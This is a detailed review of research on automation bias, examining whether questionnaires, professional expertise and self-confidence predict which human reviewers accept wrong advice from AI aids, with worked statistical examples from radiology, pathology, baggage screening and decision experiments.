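Samples of this size can't settle the matter in either direction. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and susceptibility is 0.3. If the questionnaire has a measurement reliability of 0.77 and a test with ten seeded errors has one of 0.66, noise will reduce the correlation that researchers can expect to observe:

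0.3 × √(0.77 × 0.66) ≈ 0.21

An experiment with 40 people would have about a 25% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, and one with 24 people would have about a 17% chance. Researchers would need around 170 people for an 80% chance.

In *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance* (Küper and Krämer, 2025), 250 people classified works of art by period with advice from an AI. Propensity to trust, affinity for technology and belief in their own control over technology all predicted how much they trusted the AI, and trust in turn affected reliance. This is better evidence that the questionnaires measure something real. It is still indirect, because if a trait has a small effect on trust, and trust has a small effect on reliance, the trait may hardly change reliance at all. People who trust an AI more may also accept more of its right advice as well as more of its wrong advice.

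The influence of attitudes may also fade with experience. *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, reports a study in which people screened X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants made little use of either. Among those who did use the advice, people who liked the aid better than the human adviser came to rely on it relatively more during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to reliance, even though attitudes to particular advisers should be more closely related to behaviour than a general disposition is.

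### Attitudes to AI in general

The most direct evidence on wrong advice from an AI comes from Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half computer-generated, with guidance on which was which. Some participants believed the guidance came from an AI and others believed it came from people, but in both cases it was wrong half the time.

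People followed 76% of the correct AI guidance and 45% of the wrong guidance. People judging such faces without guidance get about 67% right, so they would have given the same wrong answer about 33% of the time without it.

After the face task, participants completed the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which has 20 items and gives separate scores for positive and negative views. One of the negative items is "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister." The alphas were 0.91 for the positive items and 0.85 for the negative items.

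Pearson and colleagues counted following correct guidance as a hit and following wrong guidance as a false alarm, so their d′ measures how well people told good guidance from bad. Higher scores on the negative part of the questionnaire mean *fewer* worries about AI. Among people who thought they were getting AI guidance, each extra point on this part went with a d′ 0.19 lower. For a typical participant, that would mean following about 49% of the wrong guidance instead of 45%, and about 75% of the correct guidance instead of 78%. The score explained roughly 5% of the variance in d′ in this group. How positively people felt about AI's benefits made no significant difference.

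Attitudes to AI didn't predict the response criterion. Pearson and colleagues interpret the criterion as a tendency to call faces real, but given how they define hits and false alarms, it measures a tendency to follow the guidance. People with fewer worries about AI were therefore somewhat worse at separating good guidance from bad, but did not detectably follow more of it overall. If their attitude simply made them defer, one would expect them to follow more.

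The link was significant in the group with AI guidance but not in the group with human guidance, which suggests that attitudes to AI matter specifically when the advice comes from an AI. The researchers would have to test the difference between the groups directly to establish this. Because participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, the result shows an association rather than a prediction made in advance.

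A question at the end about how much participants had used the guidance separated them more sharply. Those who said they had always used it had followed 50% of the wrong guidance, compared with 35% for those who said they had read it but not used it. Asking people what they have just done may be more informative than asking how they feel about AI, although by then an employer could look directly at their answers on the task.

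### Choosing a scale

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) separates propensity to trust, trust in a particular system, and trusting behaviour. The choice of scale depends on which of these someone wants to measure, but none of the questionnaires measures trusting behaviour.

| Scale | Alpha | Fit for | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (total score) | 0.74 | Comparison with older studies | Whether a high scorer trusts machines too much or is generally inattentive |
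| Monitoring (revised scale) | 0.77 | Research on willingness to monitor under a heavy workload | Whether people monitor as often as they say they would |
| Alleviating Workload (revised scale) | 0.84 | Research on who chooses to hand tasks to automation | Whether they check the results |
| Propensity to trust machines | 0.89 | Estimating trust before people have used a system | Whether they will notice a reason to withdraw it |
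| Perfect automation schema | 0.64–0.69 | Exploratory research on how trust changes after an error | Dependable differences between individuals |
| General attitudes towards AI | 0.85–0.91 | Surveying how a workforce feels about AI | Who will accept a particular piece of wrong advice |

A researcher who wants one questionnaire for a study of complacency should probably pair the Monitoring scale with a behavioural measure. A propensity-to-trust scale is better for studying how people approach an unfamiliar system. An employer who wants to select reviewers should first give the scale to a large group doing similar work, then test them with seeded errors and count both the wrong advice they accept and the right advice they reject.

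An employer would probably learn more from even a very short behavioural test than from a questionnaire. A test with only four seeded errors would likely have a reliability of about 0.43, so its scores would correlate at about 0.66 (the square root of 0.43) with people's true rates on that kind of task. The Monitoring scale's correlation reached 0.38 in absolute value, and that was with behaviour people had only imagined.

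## Judging by expertise and experience

Employers usually know more about a reviewer's career than about their attitude to machines. A hospital, for example, has each radiologist's qualifications and years of service on file. Many managers would assume that senior radiologists are harder to mislead than junior ones. Some of the best evidence on who accepts wrong advice supports that assumption, but the effect of seniority depends a good deal on the kind of experience the radiologist has.

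### Skill, years and time with the aid

"Experience" can mean skill at the task, which a tester can measure as the share of cases a person gets right without help. It can also mean years in the job, or time spent with a particular aid, including any times the person has seen it fail. These often go together, but they could affect automation bias differently.

Skill should protect people because it gives them an answer of their own to compare with the aid's. How much it should protect them depends on how good the aid is. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the reviewer is right with probability s, the aid is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that the reviewer is right is

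s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + a(1 − s)]

If the aid is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who is right 70% of the time is right in about 11 of every 100 disagreements with it. A reviewer who is also right 95% of the time is right in 50. Judged by these overall rates alone, few experts should overrule a very good aid.

Skill still helps against such an aid because experts can also draw on details of the particular case, as Hart did with the dialysis catheter.

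Years of experience are a weaker guide, because people can do a task for a long time without learning how often they get it wrong. A radiologist who clears a scan with an early tumour may not learn of the mistake until years later, if ever. Routine may also make people check more quickly and less thoroughly. Practice alone did not overcome complacency in the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

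Experience with an aid could teach a reviewer where it fails, but it could also mislead them. Unless someone tells reviewers about the errors they missed, those who miss the most will overestimate the aid's accuracy the most. For example, an aid that is right 95% of the time makes about 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 40 of them and never learns of the rest will think the aid is about 96% accurate, while one who catches only 10 will think it is 99% accurate.

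### Mammograms and tumour samples

The clearest evidence that experience protects people from automation bias comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

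*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher, gives the sizes of the three groups. The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
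| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, then, very experienced readers got five or six of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions right, and inexperienced readers got two or three, so even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than either other group to follow suggestions that were too high, which tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

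The three groups did almost equally well when the advice was right. In a clinic where the aid was right 95% of the time, the same rates would give the very experienced readers an overall accuracy of about 80% and the inexperienced ones about 77%. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the large difference between the groups when the advice was wrong.

Experience was a far better predictor here than the questionnaires. The averages and spreads that Dratsch and colleagues report imply that a reader's experience group explained about 39% of the variance in accuracy under wrong advice, or about a third after correcting for the small sample. But that estimate depends heavily on five people, whose average accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 57%.

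Moderately experienced readers did only five points better than inexperienced ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If experience protects against automation bias mainly after a decade or more of practice, a hospital that requires five years' experience may gain almost nothing.

The experiment can't show whether radiologists with similar experience differed from one another. Within each group, accuracy under wrong advice had a standard deviation of 9 to 14 percentage points, and with only 12 cases per person, chance alone would produce about 11 to 14.

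The study also doesn't show how much of the gap between the groups reflects bias. Every reader saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so no one knows how many of the 12 cases they would have got right alone. Suppose the very experienced readers would have got 80% right and the inexperienced ones 35%. Both groups would then have lost about 43% of their right answers to the AI, and the whole gap would be due to skill. But 35% seems low for qualified radiologists, so the very experienced readers were probably also harder to sway. The difference between skill and bias matters to researchers studying susceptibility, but it may not matter to a manager, since the patient benefits either way.

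Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did collect unaided answers. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the same experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

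In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, a pathologist who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those with good advice, so it is not an overreliance rate. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, for example, the same reversals would make up 28% of the wrong-advice cases. Some of these reversals would probably have happened without the AI, since people don't give identical estimates two weeks apart. Nobody did both rounds unaided, so we can't tell how many.

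Seven per cent of 560 estimates is about 39 reversals, or between one and two per pathologist, which is too few to compare individuals. To study experience, Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a broader measure of reliance, based on how far each pathologist moved from their first estimate (I) to their final one (F), given the AI's estimate (A):

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Like the weight of advice, this measure is 0.5 for someone who moves halfway to the AI's estimate. Pathologists with more years of experience scored lower, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Confidence and skill don't always go together.

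The measure ignores the direction of the change, though. A pathologist who lowers an estimate from 20% to 10% after the AI suggests 40% has moved away from the advice, but still scores 0.25. Anyone whose estimates vary widely from one day to the next will therefore seem to rely on the AI. If experienced pathologists give steadier estimates, they will have lower scores even if the AI influences them just as much. The measure also does not distinguish good advice from bad.

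According to Rosbach and colleagues, Dreiseitl and Binder also found in 2005 that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed with it. The theory of technology dominance, an accounting theory from the 1990s, predicts this pattern because it holds that people with little experience of a task are more prone to rely too much on an aid. However, beginners' first answers are more often wrong, so it is sensible for them to change their minds more often.

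### Why experts can agree with an aid more often

In airport security, experts appeared to follow an aid more than novices did. For *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students, and excluded one student who performed very poorly. Participants looked for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group could use an aid that announced whether it had found a weapon. The aid always raised an alarm when a bag contained a weapon, but it was right only 75% of the time because it sometimes pointed to the wrong object in those bags or raised an alarm for a bag without a weapon.

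When the aid reported a weapon, screeners rejected the bag 76% of the time and students 58%. When it reported no weapon, screeners passed the bag 96% of the time and students 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners had a better sense of how accurate the aid was and used it to confirm their own judgments, while students used it as a guide.

A simpler explanation is that people who are good at finding weapons will agree with an aid that is also good at finding them, even if they ignore its advice. The participants who worked without the aid provide a check on this. Their average scores imply that screeners rejected about 76% of the bags with weapons and 6% of those without, while students rejected about 48% and 11%.

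The two kinds of failure were equally common, so about four in five of the aid's alerts were for bags with a weapon. Without seeing any alerts, screeners would have agreed with about

0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 6% ≈ 62%

of them. The same sum for students gives about 41%. Skill alone would therefore have produced a gap of about 21 points, slightly more than the actual gap of 18. For the aid's all-clear messages, the unaided groups would have agreed about 94% and 89% of the time, which is again close to what happened. The experts' higher agreement rates are thus no sign that they were more susceptible.

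The aid made students significantly better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, raising their average d′ from 1.15 to 1.49. It made almost no difference to the screeners, who scored 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. (These scores don't measure how well people recognised good advice.) Screeners were more willing to reject a bag when they had the aid, so they found more weapons but also raised more false alarms.

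These experts had at most three years of experience, and about 16 months on average, along with the regular training that EU rules require. Their advantage over the students is therefore better evidence for trained skill than for long service. Because the aid never missed a weapon, the experiment can't show whether expertise prevents omission errors.

### Who gains from an aid

A much larger experiment on chest X-rays found no sign that experience predicts who benefits from AI help. 140 radiologists read cases from a pool of 324 patients, some with AI predictions and some without. For each of 15 possible diagnoses, they gave a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these probabilities with reference answers and calculated how much each radiologist's average error fell with AI predictions.

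The effect of AI varied considerably among radiologists, from an improvement of 1.44 points to a worsening of 1.30. Their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. After adjusting for chance, the researchers divided 136 of the radiologists at the median gain. A perfect predictor would have separated the upper half, who improved by an average of 0.47 points, from the lower half, who got worse by an average of 0.36.

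The researchers then tried to predict the gains from whether each radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging, and had used AI tools before. Radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.070 points on average, while those predicted to gain less improved by 0.091. The difference was far from significant and in the opposite direction to the prediction. None of the three factors predicted the gains on its own either.

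This is consistent with the mammogram results, because how much a person gains from an aid is different from how readily they accept its errors. For example, an aid might get 90 of 100 two-answer cases right. A novice who would get 70 right alone accepts 12 of the aid's corrections but gives up four of the seven right answers that the aid contradicts. An expert who would get 90 right alone accepts nine corrections and gives up one of nine such answers. Both end up with eight more right answers, although the novice accepts a larger share of the aid's errors.

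The AI's accuracy mattered more than anything about the radiologist. It helped more on cases where its error was smaller. An employer who wants better average results may therefore gain more from buying a better aid than from choosing who uses it.

#### A false link between low skill and large gains

The chest X-ray researchers also tested skill directly, by asking whether radiologists who made larger errors alone gained more from the AI. When they used all the cases to measure both unaided error and gain, they found an association that was largely a statistical illusion known as regression to the mean. In that analysis, each extra point of unaided error went with an extra gain of 0.31 points (p < 0.001).

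Imagine two radiologists with the same true average error of 10 points. In a test without AI, one has a bad day and an error of 12, while the other has a good day and an error of 8. Both then use an AI that has no effect. Their luck is unlikely to repeat, so each will probably have an error of about 10. The AI now seems to have helped the "weak" radiologist by two points and harmed the "strong" one by two.

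The size of this illusion depends on how noisy the test is. Write a person's measured unaided error as T + e, where T is the true error and e is chance. The gain is the measured unaided error minus the error with AI, so e appears in both the predictor and the outcome. If the AI changes everyone's error by the same amount, the slope of gain on unaided error should be zero. Instead it comes out as

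Var(e) / [Var(T) + Var(e)]

which equals one minus the measurement reliability of the unaided score. With a reliability of 0.7, the false slope would be 0.3.

The researchers avoided this problem with split sampling, using one set of cases to measure each radiologist's unaided error and a different set to measure the gain. A lucky guess in the first set has no effect on the second, so it can't create a false link between the two measures. With this method, unaided error did not significantly predict the gain, either across all 15 diagnoses or for any single diagnosis after correcting for multiple comparisons.

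A hospital could easily make the same mistake if it gave an AI system to the radiologists with the worst results last quarter, because most of them would improve this quarter even if the system did nothing. The baggage experiment avoids this problem because it grouped people by occupation rather than test scores, and different people worked with and without the aid.

#### Harm to the ablest readers

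Average gains from automation can also hide worse performance by skilled people on difficult cases. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 readers who had examined 180 mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The software raised the detection rate of the 44 less able readers by 1.6 percentage points on 45 relatively easy cancers, but lowered that of the six most able readers by 14.5 points on 15 difficult cancers.

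The software had marked most of the easy cancers. A plausible explanation is that skilled readers, who might otherwise have found a subtle tumour, took the absence of a mark as reassurance. That would be an omission error, and it would affect skilled readers more because it makes no difference to a reader who would have missed the tumour anyway.

The result comes from six people and 15 cancers, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the data. The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 3.4 to 25.7 points. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the drop, if good luck in the unaided readings helped place those six at the top. The finding is a good reason to test senior readers on unmarked tumours, but not to prefer junior readers.

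### Judgment calls without a right answer

It is less clear that expertise protects against automation bias when a question has no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates causes and effects. Participants used an AI agent to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

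Along the way they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, they had to choose

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms by adjusting their levels of output or by comparing changes over time;
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme;
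- whether to weight farms by production or count each one equally.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and participants did not know its preference was assigned.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Half of their choices would have matched a coin flip, so the agent's preference determined about 72% of decisions. When the agent disagreed with a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, according to the German news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant.

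Both options were defensible, so none of this is a commission error. It shows deference, which may have been sensible. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. An analyst who found the agent competent at coding had some reason to defer to it on weighting.

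The same outlet reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. This is evidence against assuming that senior people are immune, but the trial was poorly suited to finding a difference between more and less experienced analysts, because each person made only four decisions and nearly everyone followed the agent on most of them. If people's true rates of following it had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reliability of the individual scores would be only about 0.27. A true correlation of 0.3 between experience and deference would then show up as about 0.16, and a trial with 50 people would have roughly a 19% chance of detecting it.

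The participants' expertise was also incomplete. KIberblick notes that they knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and that nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The right choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost depends on what a cooperative needs, which a statistician may never have considered. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so many of the analysts may have had no opinion of their own to defend.

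They also showed little sign of noticing the influence. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. If an employer asks experts whether they reached a conclusion independently, they may sincerely but mistakenly say that they did.

### Seeing the aid fail

An expert who has never seen an aid make a mistake lacks important knowledge about it. In the mammogram experiment, the first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave radiologists reason to trust the system just before it began to fail. Some of the very experienced readers may have been drawing on decades of experience with mammograms but only about 10 cases with the AI.

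In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether training can supply that knowledge. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and some of them encountered wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis, which measures checking directly instead of inferring it from errors.

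Participants who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Those who accepted a wrong diagnosis also tended to check least. The experiment had so few participants that it is better evidence about checking than about how many errors training would prevent. It is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training doesn't prevent automation bias, since a person can look up more information and still give the aid's answer too much weight.

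Bahner and colleagues' result suggests that an employer should ask a candidate which of an aid's errors they have seen, not only how long they have used it. A reviewer who has used a system for two years without noticing an error could be less prepared than one who has spent an afternoon looking at its 20 worst mistakes. But what the reviewer learns from those mistakes may not apply to a new version, which can fail on different cases.

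### When expertise protects

Expertise is most likely to protect reviewers who can work out the answer from the evidence in the case, form an opinion before deferring to the aid, and know that it can be wrong about that kind of case. The very experienced mammogram readers probably had the necessary knowledge but no warning that the aid could be wrong about such cases. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had general skill, but the decisions had no right answer for them to find.

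Experts must also be willing to spend time checking the AI's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud as they used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants with more data-science expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they finished less as a result. Employers who reward people for the number of cases they complete may discourage experts from working this carefully.

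An employer who wants accurate decisions should prefer people who do well unaided, whether or not they are less susceptible to automation bias. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists who made smaller errors alone also made smaller errors with the AI, and this held under split sampling.

A person's overall accuracy can still overstate how many of an aid's errors they will catch, because the cases the aid gets wrong may be difficult for people too. A radiologist who reads 95% of all scans correctly might correctly read only 60% of those the software gets wrong. That radiologist would miss 40% of the software's errors even if its output never influenced them.

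An employer can measure both a candidate's knowledge and their susceptibility to automation bias with a test that includes past cases a decision aid got wrong. The candidate's score on these cases without the aid shows how many of its errors they know enough to catch, and the drop in their score when they see its advice shows how many of those they then miss.

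## Judging by self-confidence

Reviewers can know the right answer and still give it up when an aid contradicts them. Their self-confidence, which an employer can ask about in a few minutes, should affect how often this happens. Confidence helps predict how often people accept advice, but it is much less useful for predicting whether they can tell wrong advice from right.

### Trust in the machine against confidence in oneself

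The best-known finding comes from John Lee and Neville Moray's 1994 study, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could control each of the plant's three parts by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They had to cope with faults, and they rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They generally chose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and manual control when it didn't.

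Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 7 out of 10. One rates their own skill at 5 and leaves the controller on, while the other rates theirs at 9 and switches it off. If a fault then lowers the first operator's trust to 4, the rule predicts that they will take over too. The rule uses only the operators' ratings of the controller and themselves, so its prediction for the second operator is the same whether or not they are skilled.

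Self-confidence also helps explain why trust alone is a weak predictor of reliance on automation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of only 0.13 between people's trust in automation and their reliance on it.

Patton also tested the rule in one experiment, where about 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled up and twice chose whether to have an automatic alert. Those who never chose the alert had far more self-confidence than trust, and those who chose it both times had the smallest gap. However, Patton asked about trust and confidence after people had chosen, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices.

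In a second experiment, 50 people tried to spot a hostile ship among harmless ones. An aid raised their success rate from 26% to 43%, but people who did badly without it were no more likely to turn it on (the correlation between unaided accuracy and use was 0.007). The gap between trust in the aid and self-confidence correlated with use at 0.27, explaining about 7% of the variance. This correlation narrowly missed statistical significance, and some people with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid.

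Turning on a machine is also a different decision from accepting its advice in a particular case. A radiologist whose hospital has already installed the software still has to decide whether to accept its advice on each scan.

### Confidence in a skill and in an answer

Researchers use "confidence" to mean several different beliefs. General self-efficacy is the belief that one can cope with most things. Task confidence is narrower, as when a radiologist thinks they are good at reading mammograms. Answer confidence is narrower still, as when the radiologist is 80% sure that a particular scan is clear.

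Of these, only answer confidence varies from case to case, so only it can help a reviewer decide which advice to reject. A reviewer with high task confidence may defend all their answers equally, including the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, defending every answer equally shifts the criterion towards rejecting advice but does not improve sensitivity.

Prinzel studied task confidence, or self-efficacy, in 30 people, most of them qualified or trainee pilots. They first did a dull monitoring task and rated how well they could do it. Prinzel then split them into high and low self-efficacy groups that were equally good at the task, a rare attempt to separate confidence from skill. A week later they did the flight simulation from the early complacency experiments, in which they had to catch engine malfunctions that the automation missed.

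Only people with low self-efficacy became complacent, and only when the automation's accuracy was constant. But when the workload increased and people could hand a tracking task to the automation, 87% of the low self-efficacy group did so, compared with none of the high group. Prinzel called self-efficacy a "double-edged" sword because confident people monitored the automation better but refused help they could have used.

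The result for complacency is suspiciously strong. Prinzel's statistics imply that whether people were in the high or low group accounted for about 90% of the variance in their detection scores. Few questionnaires predict any behaviour that well, let alone questionnaires about a different task, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

A larger experiment, reported by Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, measured people's confidence in single answers. In it, 216 people judged from a set of figures whether patients had heart disease and whether home teams had won football matches. They answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before an AI model gave advice. They saw the advice only when it contradicted their answer, which happened 2,669 times, and they switched to it in 45% of those cases.

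Each extra point of confidence lowered the chance of switching by about 0.49 percentage points, so an answer rated 80 was about 10 percentage points less likely to change than one rated 60. Among the pathologists who estimated tumour cells, the more confident also relied less on the AI. But the figure combines a difference between people, with confident people switching less than others, and a tendency for everyone to switch less on the answers they feel surest about. Only the difference between people would help an employer choose between candidates.

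People accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice (roughly 46% and 44% of the time), judging by the accuracy figures that Kornowicz and Thommes report. They switched to the model's advice more often on heart disease (54%) than on football (38%), although the advice they saw was right only 53% of the time on heart disease and 69% on football. Nobody had told them how accurate the model was or which of their answers were right, so they had little besides their own confidence to judge the advice by.

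Two of the 12 personal characteristics in the same analysis were statistically significant. Older people switched less, by 0.36 percentage points per year of age, or about 11 points for a 30-year gap. People who scored higher on openness, the personality trait linked to curiosity and imagination, also switched less, by roughly four points for each point on a five-point scale. Neither result would remain significant after correcting for testing 12 characteristics at once. Both also concern advice in general, so they don't show that older or more open people are better at resisting *wrong* advice. Attitudes to AI and affinity for technology did not predict switching.

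People still differed a great deal in ways that none of these measures captured. The model's estimate of these differences implies that when an average participant would switch 45% of the time, someone one standard deviation less inclined to switch would do so about 20% of the time, and someone one standard deviation more inclined about 72% of the time.

### When confidence tracks correctness

Confidence protects a reviewer only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sorts answers by whether a person's confidence matches their correctness, meaning that it is high when they are right and low when they are wrong. People who are overconfident in a wrong answer may dismiss good advice, while those who are underconfident in a right answer can easily give it up when the advice is bad.

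Suppose two reviewers give identical first answers to 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Half the cases are clear, and they get 45 of those 50 right. The other half are unclear, so they guess and get 25 right. One reviewer is well calibrated and reports 90% confidence in the clear cases and 50% in the unclear ones. The other is overconfident and reports 95% every time. Both then see advice from an aid. They know it is right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Each keeps any answer they are more than 80% sure of and otherwise takes the aid's.

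The aid contradicts 14 of their right answers and 24 of their wrong ones:

| | Well calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 14) | 5 | 0 |
| Right advice accepted (out of 24) | 20 | 0 |
| Final answers correct (out of 100) | 85 | 70 |

A test that counted only seeded errors would rank the overconfident reviewer first, even though they gain nothing from the aid and get 15 fewer answers right. An underconfident reviewer who was only 50% sure of every answer would accept all 38 contradictory recommendations and get 80 answers right, the same as the aid alone.

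Ma and colleagues measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. It sorts a person's answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. The well-calibrated reviewer scores 0. The overconfident reviewer claims 95% confidence but gets only 70% of the answers right, so scores 0.25.

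A low score isn't enough, however, because reviewers need to be able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, as well as know how accurate they are on average. A reviewer who reported 70% confidence in every answer would also score 0, because 70% of the answers are right. But that reviewer would have no idea which cases were unclear, and would accept all the aid's advice, good and bad.

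Ma and colleagues tried to improve people's calibration when predicting incomes. Asking people to consider why they might be wrong brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, as did giving them feedback on their calibration. In a further experiment with an AI, better-calibrated people performed better and rejected correct advice less often, but they accepted wrong advice just as often.

That result is disappointing for anyone hoping to reduce automation bias by teaching people to judge themselves accurately. It makes sense if many participants started out overconfident, since losing confidence makes people more open to both right and wrong advice. In the example above, turning the overconfident reviewer into the well-calibrated one would raise the number of pieces of wrong advice accepted from zero to five.

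### People who overrate themselves

If overconfidence makes people stubborn, those who overrate themselves should reject wrong advice as well as right advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested this and got a more confusing result. They gave 249 people six logic problems with advice from an AI that was right on four and wrong on two. Afterwards, people estimated how many they had got right, and the researchers compared the 101 who guessed too high with the rest.

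People who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated accurately. But when their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, those who overrated themselves kept the right answer only 27% of the time, compared with 41% for people who estimated accurately and 67% for people who underrated themselves.

The experiment can't show that overrating oneself leads people both to reject good advice and to accept bad advice. The researchers formed the groups from people's final scores, which already included the effect of the advice, so accepting wrong advice helped put people in the group that overrated itself. Suppose two people each get four problems right at first and both estimate four at the end. If one of them gave up a right answer because of the AI, that person finished with three and was counted as overrating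 themselves. Each person also saw only two wrong recommendations.

Some participants then worked through a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Among those who had overrated themselves, the share of right answers they kept when the AI gave wrong advice rose from 29% to 52%. Among those who had underrated themselves, it fell from 72% to 30%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group overconfident or given them a worse opinion of the AI. Regression to the mean could also explain much of both changes.

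### How an aid changes confidence

People's self-confidence can change as they use an aid, and not always in a sensible direction. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found that people's confidence in themselves, rather than their confidence in the AI, drove their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. People often blamed themselves for bad outcomes, so they kept relying on an AI that was performing poorly.

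Wrong advice can also make people more confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

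In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with only 6% for those who could consult it. When nothing was at stake, the share of correct answers across the experiments was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. The AI could hardly ever supply a right answer, so access to it prevented about two-thirds of the right answers people would otherwise have given.

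Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one experiment, with 812 people. Without the AI, people rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the answers right, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy. With the AI, their confidence rose to 76 and their accuracy fell to 10%. Small payments for right answers and fines for wrong ones narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only a little. With these incentives, the AI raised confidence from 38 to 74 and lowered accuracy from 33% to 17%.

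Nobody had warned participants that this chatbot was nearly always wrong, so a rating of 76 may have been a fair estimate of how often chatbots are right. If so, the rating did not measure how much participants trusted their own knowledge.

The timing of the confidence question therefore matters a great deal, because the same reviewer might look resistant or gullible depending on when it is asked. Kornowicz and Thommes asked before giving advice and found that confident people accepted less of it. A tester who asked afterwards could easily find the opposite, because people who had just accepted a fluent wrong answer would feel sure of it.

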